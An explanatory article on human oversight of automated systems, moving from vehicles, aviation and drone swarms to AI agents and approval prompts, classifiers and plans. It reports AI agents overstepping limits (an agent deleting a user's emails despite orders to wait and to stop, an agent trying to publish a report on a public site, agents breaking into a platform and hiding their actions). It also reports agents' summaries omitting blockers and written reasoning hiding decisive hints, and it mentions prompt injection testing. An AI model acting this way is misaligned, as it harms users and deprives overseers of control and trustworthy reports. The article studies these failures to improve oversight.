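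Uber later removed the pause, kept the tracking history of reclassified objects and left Volvo's system switched on. Fortune (2019) reported Uber's own estimate that the revised software would have started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact. Uber had already studied that crash in detail, so its estimate is little evidence of how the software would handle an unfamiliar one.

The operator had been streaming a television show and had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds. Uber had cameras facing its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings, and about five months before the crash it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. After the crash, Uber also made changes to keep operators' attention on the road. It restored the second operator and installed a camera system that alerts operators who look away for several seconds.

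### Handing over control

A takeover request is a signal for a driver to take back control of an automated vehicle. The NTSB describes two kinds in Uber's cars. When a car was about to leave the mapped area, it sounded an alert, and if the operator did not respond, it sounded another and gradually slowed. When a sensor failed, the alert came only as the automation switched off. Software can give ample notice of the edge of a map but little or none of a sudden fault, so a company can't promise its drivers the same warning time in every case.

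Response times to takeover requests can make a design look better than it is. A driver who grips the wheel after 3 seconds may need several more to find the hazard, so a test should also record whether the car avoids it. Too much notice can also cause problems. A driver who takes control two minutes early does work the automation could have done, and one who waits may forget the request.

Control can also pass back and forth many times during a task. In the November 2025 report *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues had 24 US Army aviators handle four simulated tasks at once. The tasks, which included a fuel task and a radio task, were much like those in Ranes's study. Software estimated the aviators' workload from the tasks in progress. When the estimate rose too high, automation that was 80% or 85% reliable took over one task, and when it fell too low,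 the aviator got a task back.

Each aviator completed four ten-minute sessions, one for each combination of two displays and two kinds of handoff. One display had an extra panel showing the estimated workload, a forecast for the next five seconds and the limits that triggered a handoff. In voluntary handoffs, a coloured switch suggested a change and the aviator decided whether to make it. In forced handoffs, the software moved the task without the aviator's approval.

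| | No panel, forced | No panel, voluntary | Panel, forced | Panel, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension (0–1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection (0–1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Multitasking efficiency (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Radio task score (%) | 48 | 62 | 41 | 77 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, 0–100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |

Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel raised workload and harmed situation awareness, and they recommend hiding it by default and making handoffs voluntary. Their averages contradict much of the case for hiding it. With the panel, aviators scored higher on projection and multitasked more efficiently, and their workload ratings did not differ significantly. Only comprehension was better without it. Vogl and colleagues may have misinterpreted the multitasking scores. They reversed the scores so that a high number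 would mean high workload, but later they seem to read a high number as high efficiency. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the study is poor evidence against transparency.

The case for voluntary handoffs is stronger. When aviators made the handoff decision themselves, they understood the situation better, including which tasks had been automated, and did much better on the radio task. However, they scored slightly lower on questions about what was happening at that moment. They also looked less at the fuel task while it was automated. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as greater trust, but they did not count how many of the automation's errors each aviator caught, so it could equally be complacency.

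In a voluntary handoff, unlike a forced one, the pilot gets notice of the change and chooses whether to make it. Either the notice or the choice could explain the benefit of voluntary handoffs. A third test condition could separate the two by showing a five-second countdown before a forced handoff. If comprehension recovered, surprise would have been the main problem, and designers could keep forced handoffs for moments when a pilot is too busy to decide.

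### When there is less time to read

In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft tested whether a display that saves the operator guesswork can make up for a shorter deadline. Participants performed their laboratory's uncrewed-vehicle task with either 25 or 12 seconds for each decision. With 12 seconds, they used the automated aid less accurately and reported more workload. Greater transparency improved accuracy, perceived trust and usability overall, but it did not reduce these effects of the shorter deadline.

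Transparency can still help under time pressure. Suppose a fuller display raises accuracy by 4 percentage points at either deadline, and shortening the deadline from 25 seconds to 12 lowers it by 6 points with either display. People with 12 seconds then do better with the fuller display than with the plain one, but still worse than people with the plain display and 25 seconds. The 12-second limit was tight. In the laboratory's earlier experiment, people given 25 seconds took 11 or 12 on average to reach a correct decision, so a 12-second limit would have cut many of those decisions short.

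Designers who can't extend a deadline can reduce what the operator has to read. Scali and Macredie argue in *Shared Mental Models as a Way of Managing Transparency* that people can absorb only so much per second, so under time pressure a system has to compress information or omit it. They prefer to compress it by switching to a more abstract picture of the situation. In their example, a software navigator directs a human driver to a series of places. When there are few places, it shows the position of each and the planned order. As new places are added faster, it shows only the next stop and a map of where the rest are densest.

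This could help the drone operator during a storm, when ten separate reroutes might become one message: "All flights avoiding the river, lowest battery on landing 24%." But the summary would leave out the one route that passes the crane. Scali and Macredie, who had not yet tested the idea, acknowledge that a more abstract picture loses detail. They add that people need to practise with both pictures beforehand, or the switch could confuse them.

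### Moving explanations to a quieter time

A more thorough solution is to explain the system when nobody is in a hurry. *Multimodal, Adaptable, and Dynamic Human Autonomy Team Relationships* (Barber, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues, 2022) builds on an argument by Miller. Miller points out that organisations often automate a task because the operator is too busy to do it, which means the operator is also too busy to read why the automation acted as it did. In other cases, the machine acts faster than anyone can read, or the communication link is down.

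Miller proposes displaced transparency, which means giving the operator much of the same information before or after the action instead of during it. Human teams already do this through planning, training and debriefing. Suppose the drone operator and the planner's engineers agree before a shift that if gusts at the river exceed 40 km/h, drones will go round by the north and land with at least 20% of their battery. When drone 3 turns north at noon, the operator already knows why and what will follow. The display needs to report only departures from the plan, and can do so in as little as one word.

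A review after the shift comes too late to change that day's flights, but it can correct the operator's idea of how the planner works and show the engineers which of its rules are poor. There is good evidence that reviews help human teams, including a meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and Cerasoli in which debriefs improved effectiveness by about 25% on average. It is less certain that people gain as much from reviewing a machine's decisions, because many machines cannot answer questions about their reasoning or change how they work afterwards, as a colleague can.

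Barber and colleagues apply the idea to software that helps the US Air Force defend against small drones. The software ranks possible responses, and under some conditions it may respond by itself, which can confuse operators who don't know those conditions. Barber and colleagues would divide the explanation among four stages:

| Stage | What the operator learns |
|---|---|
| Training | What the software is for and how it was designed |
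| Briefing before a mission | How it will approach this task, and what the surroundings imply |
| During the mission | What it is doing now, with further detail available on request |
| Review afterwards | Why it acted as it did at particular moments |

The paper proposes an experiment to test whether this sequence improves trust, communication and reliance, but it reports no results. In Pharmer's loosely controlled comparison, students used an aid better after a briefing on how it worked, which offers some indirect support.

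Giving operators information before or after an operation, instead of during it, has drawbacks. A briefing can cover only what someone foresaw, so last week's training could not have mentioned a crane that went up yesterday. The operator has to remember the plan, possibly for months, and a software update may make it wrong. A shared plan can also create false confidence. If drone 3 loses its link and leaves the agreed route, the operator will still assume it is following the plan. Most importantly, an explanation that arrives after a drone has hit a crane gives nobody a chance to prevent the accident. Operators can therefore learn how the system works in general at quieter times, but they need facts about the present situation, and the chance to intervene, during the operation.

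### Before an action or after it

An explanation given a few seconds before an action can have a different effect from one given a few seconds after. *Look Who's Talking Now* (Du et al., 2019) tested this with 32 people in a simulated automated car. The car explained its actions beforehand, explained them afterwards, gave no explanation, or explained and then let the driver approve or reject the action. People trusted and preferred the car more when explanations came before the action, but their anxiety and workload did not differ.

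An explanation given in advance may reassure drivers because it removes the surprise. It is also the only kind they can use to stop a mistake, but measures of trust and preference do not show whether they would have done so.

After an error, a message may work best when people next have to decide whether to rely on the system. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015), in *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, had people follow a robot in a virtual building and then let it make a mistake. The robot apologised, promised to do better or gave people a reason to trust it. None of these messages worked immediately after the mistake, but all of them could work during a simulated emergency evacuation, when people had to decide whether to follow the robot again. One likely reason is that people can use a message more easily when a decision depends on it.

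The experiment measured whether people followed the robot again. That is an improvement only if the robot is reliable enough to follow, and an apology does not fix a faulty planner. A more useful message for the drone operator would give evidence, such as "Map of this site updated this morning", beside the next route near a building site. If the map is still out of date, a warning at the same point would help the operator refuse the route.

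### When an operator should wait

Unlike the systems discussed so far, some swarms can respond better to a later command than to an earlier one. Their members coordinate by reacting to their neighbours, and a command that reaches them before they have settled can scatter them or set them working against each other. Swarm researchers use the term "neglect benevolence" for cases where leaving the swarm alone for a while gives a better result than commanding it at once.

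Suppose a swarm needs 60 seconds to gather into formation and then 40 seconds to fly to a new area. If it has to fly while still gathering, the rest of the gathering takes twice as long and delays its arrival. For a command sent after t seconds, where t is 60 or less:

total time = t + 2 × (60 − t) + 40

Of the four timings compared here, an operator who always acts as fast as possible gets the worst result. The swarm arrives after 160 seconds if the operator sends the command immediately, after 130 seconds if the operator waits 30, and after 100 seconds if the operator waits 60. Waiting longer than 60 seconds only adds to the total, so a command sent after 90 seconds again gives 130.

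To time a command well, the operator has to know how far the swarm has settled, which is hard to judge from hundreds of moving dots. Nagavalli and colleagues (2015), in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms*, found that people could learn to come close to the best timing, and that displays showing the swarm's progress towards agreement could help. The "decide" command in Roundtree's experiment also worked only from when a site had enough support until the collective began to move. A progress bar like the one Bhagat Smith and colleagues later added shows the operator when a command will start to work and when it will be too late.

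The operator also may not have time to wait. If the swarm will reach a storm in 50 seconds, the operator can't wait 60 seconds for it to settle, even though an early command will work badly. An operator who has learned to leave a swarm alone may also take too long to notice that it is stuck rather than settling. A display that shows the expected settling time would help the operator tell the difference.

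### Interruptions, early alarms and late effects

A timely message about one problem interrupts work on another. Suppose four drones each send 12 messages an hour, and the operator needs 5 seconds to read each message and another 15 to return to the interrupted task. The operator loses 16 minutes an hour. If only 8 of the 48 messages are urgent, the display could show those immediately and group the other 40 into four batches, one every 15 minutes. The total then falls to 7 minutes, because the operator is interrupted 12 times instead of 48. Batching delays some messages by up to 15 minutes, so the display should hold back only those that can wait that long.

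Earlier alarms give operators more time to respond but are more often false. Suppose a collision alarm can sound 25 seconds before a predicted collision, when 20 alarms in 21 are false, or 10 seconds before, when half are. The operator and drone together need 17 seconds to respond. Operators will probably learn to ignore the early alarm, and they can't respond to the late one in time. An alarm at 17 seconds would still often be false and would leave no margin for a slow response.

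A better design gives the operator more time. If the drone stops and hovers automatically 10 seconds before a possible collision, the operator has minutes instead of seconds to look at the picture. A false alarm then uses some battery and delays the parcel slightly. A software agent that waits for approval before it sends an email also gives its operator more time.

This works only where pausing is safe. A car that brakes hard for a false alarm may be hit from behind. Of the 37 crashes and incidents that the NTSB lists for Uber's self-driving test cars before the Tempe crash, 25 were rear-end collisions in which another vehicle struck the test car. The list does not show how many followed needless braking, but it makes Uber's concern about false alarms understandable. That concern does not justify pausing without alerting the operator, because an alert would not have made the car brake.

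Delay after a command causes different problems. If drone 3 takes 8 seconds to respond to "move 50 metres east", an operator who sees nothing happen may send the command again, and the drone will end up 100 metres away. An immediate "command received, turning in 8 seconds" would prevent the mistake without making the drone any faster. Longer delays make it harder to learn from experience. An operator who changes the planner's priorities at nine o'clock and sees a late parcel at noon cannot easily tell whether the change, the wind or the traffic delayed it. A log linking each late delivery to the settings in force when the planner chose the route would let the operator check at the end of the shift.

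## How do these factors apply to AI agents built on language models?

The operator of a software agent also depends heavily on logs. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, calling other software or messaging other agents. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex write, edit and run programs, while personal agents handle someone's email, files and accounts. Both can work for hours. Whoever sets the task is usually also the operator and, unlike FlyTrex's pilots, needs no credential or training.

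Suppose someone at the delivery company asks an agent to find out why some customers get late-delivery emails for parcels that arrived on time, and to fix the problem. The agent takes 600 actions in two hours, including reading the company's code, searching its delivery records, changing a program and emailing apologies to customers.

| Factor | What the operator has | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
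| Observability | A log of commands, files and web pages, plus status reports | The log is too long to read |
| Explainability | The agent's written reasoning and its closing summary | Either may leave out what mattered |
| Predictability | A plan shown before the work starts | The agent meets things the plan did not foresee |
| Directability | Pausing, editing the plan, permissions, undo | Some actions have no undo |
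| Timing | Approval requests and notifications | They come too often, or after the action |

At ten seconds per action, reading the whole log would take 100 minutes, so most operators will read the summary instead. The model itself writes the summary, whereas the software around the model records the log.

Permissions are limits that the surrounding software enforces, such as letting the agent read delivery records but not change them. Actions are easier to undo here than in flight, because developers keep earlier versions of their code and can restore them. In Anthropic's sample of about a million tool calls (single uses of a tool), 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, about five of the 600 actions would be irreversible, such as sending the apologies.

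### Approving one action at a time

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked its users to approve actions before it took them. This is management by consent, which in theory gives the operator full control. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts.

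A 97% approval rate does not prove carelessness, because perfect reviewers would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were safe. To test the reviewers, Anthropic needed commands that it knew were dangerous. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and did not tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Anthropic then ran the same commands past auto mode, in which an automatic check called a classifier reviews the agent's actions instead of the user. The published totals give four groups:

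| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier caught 89%. Testers caught about 17% early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone.

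If the testers approved safe commands as often as users approve prompts in general, their sensitivity (d′) was about 0.8, compared with around 2 in the experiments with uncrewed vehicles. The comparison is rough because Anthropic did not report how often the testers refused safe commands. It also did not report how often the classifier blocked safe commands, which matters because a check that blocked every command would catch all the unsafe ones.

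The testers also had less to lose than real users, because they worked in a test environment where a deleted database would not have been theirs. The cost-of-checking account predicts that people in that position check less, but also that many real users will approve commands without reading them. Suppose one command in 5,000 is harmful, careful reading catches 80% of the harmful ones, and running a harmful command costs $500. Reading a command then saves 8 cents on average. If it takes 15 seconds and the developer's time is worth $1 a minute, it costs 25 cents. If running a harmful command would cost $10,000, reading saves $1.60 on average, which is more than the 25 cents it costs. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems (the ones customers use).

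Evidence from real use agrees with the experiment's result but is weaker. In Anthropic's analysis of sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, though, and those who followed Anthropic's advice would have kept manual approval for the riskiest work, which could produce a gap by itself.

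Simon Willison, a software developer, accepts that confirmation fatigue is real but points out that the classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries more about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the agent in a web page or email that it will read. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, made 720 such attempts against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even without the classifier, so the test is mainly evidence that the models themselves resist prompt injection.

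When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. The user, who has had little recent practice, then has to start reviewing commands just when the agent is having difficulty. Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants in 1983.

Cursor, which makes another coding agent, reports that its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that users are interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats in this mode. Users could find it easier to take each interruption seriously when there are fewer of them, but that depends on how many of the blocks are justified, which these figures don't show.

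### Watching and interrupting

Users who stop approving each action can still watch the agent and step in. Anthropic studied this in February 2026, before auto mode became the default. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions behind them, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns to about 9%. (A turn is the stretch from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

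Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee their agents, but now do so by monitoring and intervening instead of approving each step. In the older vocabulary, this is a shift from management by consent to management by exception. The conclusion is plausible, but interruption counts can't confirm it. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input anyway. As with the drone operator who cancels 20 reroutes, the interruption rate also leaves out problems nobody noticed.

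The reasons for interrupting give a better idea of what users were doing. Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions into groups:

- In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction.
- In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.
- In 7%, the user had received enough help to carry on alone.
- In another 7%, the user wanted to take the next step personally.
- In 5%, the user changed the requirements.

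In much of what looks like oversight here, people are adding knowledge that the agent lacks, as in the planning example from Chen and colleagues. Adding knowledge is valuable, but it takes a different skill from catching an agent that is about to do damage.

Agents also stop on their own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Fong's robot also asked questions, but this approach works only when the system recognizes that it is unsure. An agent that wrongly assumes every apology should include a refund won't stop to ask about it.

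The figures describe short stretches of work, with a median turn of about 45 seconds and only one turn in a thousand longer than about 45 minutes. People who interrupt a 45-second turn are probably still at the screen, while someone who leaves an agent running overnight can't interrupt it until morning. In Anthropic's wider sample, humans were involved in a smaller share of tool calls on highly complex tasks (67%) than on minimally complex ones (87%). Both percentages are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

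### Reviewing a plan first

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are asked to approve, but only 3% of permission prompts for single commands. A plan is presented once, covers the whole task and is written in ordinary language, so operators can compare it with what they want. A rejected plan wasn't necessarily dangerous, since the user may have wanted something else, but the rejections do show that people use the chance to redirect the work.

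Plan review is less certain to improve the result. In a 2025 experiment by He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 248 people used an assistant that wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulation. The six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill, carried different levels of risk. Some participants could change the plan, some could step in during execution, and some could do both. The assistant worked well when the plan was good and people stepped in where necessary during execution. But plans that only looked plausible easily misled people, much as fluent explanations can in decision aids.

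Magentic-UI, a research prototype that Microsoft released in 2025, lets the user and agent write the plan together. The user can edit or reorder steps and interrupt at any time, and the agent asks for approval before actions that may be hard to reverse. Microsoft tested it on question-answering tasks that require browsing the web and reading files. The agent completed 30.3% of the tasks alone and 51.9% with a simulated user who had extra information about each task, although it asked that user for help in only 10% of the tasks.

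A little help at the right moment can therefore make a big difference. But the simulated user was another language model, always attentive and well informed. Real operators may behave quite differently, as Ashcraft found with swarms, so Microsoft's figures are better evidence of what the agent lacks than of how much help people will give it.

A plan also can't cover what the agent finds along the way. In one incident inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive. It then tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, but auto mode blocked the attempt. A plan that listed "upload the report" would have been accurate, and an attentive reader would have approved it. For the late-delivery task, "email the affected customers" looks equally harmless until the agent's search wrongly returns 40,000 of them. A plan could guard against this with a condition, such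 as requiring the agent to ask again before emailing more than 50 people. Klein and colleagues would call such a condition a policy.

### Does the agent's account match what it did?

Many models write out reasoning before they act or answer. This seems to give the operator an explanation that other systems lack, but it is uncertain whether the text describes what actually produced the answer.

Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning reflects what led to its answer by changing something that affects the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. In a 2025 Anthropic study by Chen, Benton and colleagues, models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If a model chose C only with the hint, the hint almost certainly caused the switch. In such cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned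 the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's about 39%. In the rest, the reasoning gave a different justification.

Those models are old, and the percentages don't apply to current ones. A model also needs little reasoning to use a hint on an exam question, so it may be able to do so without writing anything down, while an agent working through a two-hour task probably has to write more. The method is still sound, and it shows that reasoning can look complete while leaving out the decisive influence. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, partly because they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* notes that a model can do better in alignment tests while its written reasoning becomes harder to monitor.

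Agents' summaries can also omit obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the new models did this more often in two tests, though they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses the omissions under the heading "Blocker Deception". Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced them.

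This kind of omission is hard for an operator to catch because nothing in the summary looks wrong. Suppose the agent could not open last month's delivery records and tested its repair on three invented parcels instead. The summary "Fixed the late-delivery emails and tested the change" would be true, but it would leave out both facts, which the operator would want to know. The log still contains the failed attempt to open the file, so good observability can make up for a poor explanation if something draws the operator's attention to the right line. A designer could have the surrounding software automatically add failed commands and skipped tests to every summary, so that the operator does not depend on the model to report them.

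### An agent that did not stop

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, lost control of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that people connect to their own accounts. She was running it on a Mac Mini at home. She had tried it on a test inbox for weeks, and The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that she came to trust it because it worked well there. She then gave it access to her real inbox, asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so.

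The agent began deleting emails anyway. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, Yue twice ordered it to stop, in different words, without effect. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac Mini and shut down its processes there. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent "attempted" to delete emails.

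The usual explanation is compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long task fills the window, the software replaces earlier text with a shorter summary, which can omit details. Yue's real inbox was much larger than the test one, and she said that during compaction the agent lost her instruction to wait.

This explains the deletions but not why Yue's commands to stop them failed. Readers told her that OpenClaw has a built-in "stop" command that works if the user sends that word alone. If they are right, OpenClaw may have passed her longer messages to the agent as ordinary conversation.

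Observability was good enough, because Yue could see the deletions as they happened. Directability failed in two ways: her limit on the agent existed only as a sentence in a conversation, and her stop command depended on the malfunctioning system. Read-only access to the inbox would have prevented the deletions regardless of compaction. A stop button on her phone that ended the process without going through the model would have let her stop the agent without running to her computer. After the incident, the agent recorded her instruction in a memory file that compaction does not touch. This is an improvement, but the model still has to read the rule and follow it.

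Predictability had failed earlier. Weeks of success on the test inbox gave Yue little basis for predicting how the agent would handle the real one, because the fault depended on how full the context window was. As with the age of the drone planner's map, the operator had no particular reason to check this.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its models, published in September 2026, addresses the same problem through the model's behavior. Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, describes the code's single overriding objective as ensuring that humans retain meaningful control over AI. Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) adds that the models must never resist correction or shutdown, must communicate in ways people can understand, and must count any violation of the code as a failure.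 The last rule is meant for models that go to dangerous lengths to finish a task. Microsoft asked for public comments before using the code in training, and a revised version is to guide its models from 2027.

Such a rule would help if a model understood a stop command and worked around it, but it would not obviously have helped Yue. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that OpenClaw was trying to avoid shutdown, and a model that accepts every shutdown order in principle can still fail to act on one. A company that adopts Microsoft's rule would still need a switch that stops the agent without relying on the model to comply.

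### What carries over from vehicles and decision aids

The clearest parallel is in what people fail to refuse. Claude Code's testers, like the participants in the vehicle experiments, let bad proposals through, and they got worse with repetition, as research on vigilance would predict. The remedy is also familiar. The classifier plays the part for dangerous commands that Volvo's automatic brakes could have played in Tempe. It can't replace the operator's judgement about purposes, though. No general check knows that the delivery company has promised one large customer never to contact its recipients directly.

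AI agents can act faster than their operators can intervene. An agent that deletes five emails a second will delete 300 in the minute its operator takes to reach the right machine, so a veto after the action has started is nearly worthless. But a software agent can usually wait safely, unlike a drone with a draining battery or a car in traffic. If it pauses for an hour before sending an email, the email is usually just late. Designers can therefore let operators intervene before each irreversible action and give them as long as they need. Some tasks, such as moving a live database, are exceptions because stopping halfway may be worse than finishing or never starting.

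The number of agents matters much as the number of drones does. Approving all 600 of an agent's actions at ten seconds each takes 100 of the 120 minutes, so one person can supervise only one agent. If the operator reviews only the five irreversible actions, at two minutes each, one person could in principle supervise twelve agents. This assumes that the software identifies all five, that reviews don't come up at the same time, and that two minutes is enough to recall what each agent was doing. Twelve unrelated tasks are probably also harder to keep in mind than twelve similar flights.

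Swarm displays are of limited use for monitoring AI agents. Roundtree's abstract display could represent 200 drones as four shaded quadrants because all 200 were doing the same job. Agents doing different jobs, such as repairing a program, booking flights and answering customers, have no common state to summarise. Large groups of agents can also mislead operators if the display relies on what the agents report. Reuters describes a July 2026 attack in which a swarm of roughly 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and at times tried to hide what they had done.

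Research on showing a system's reasons requires the most care to apply to language models. The Recommender's bar graphs displayed the calculation the aid had used, but a language model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its output. The findings on transparent aids apply better to logs, test results and records of changed files, which the operator can check against what actually happened.

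Learning where a system fails is one of the operator's main defences, and it is also harder with agents because their work is so varied. Marvin's users needed dozens of rounds of the same simple task to learn its error boundary. The operator of a general-purpose agent may never give it the same task twice, and the model may change every few months. Permissions are less affected by these changes, because an agent that cannot delete emails will not delete them on an unfamiliar task either.

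Most of the field data comes from software development, where checking is unusually easy. The delivery company, for example, can run the repaired program on last month's parcels and count the false emails. Anthropic expects that the shift from approving steps to monitoring may be slower, or look different, where checking an agent's output takes as much expertise as producing it. A lawyer who gets a 60-page contract from an agent has no test to run, so they have to read it.
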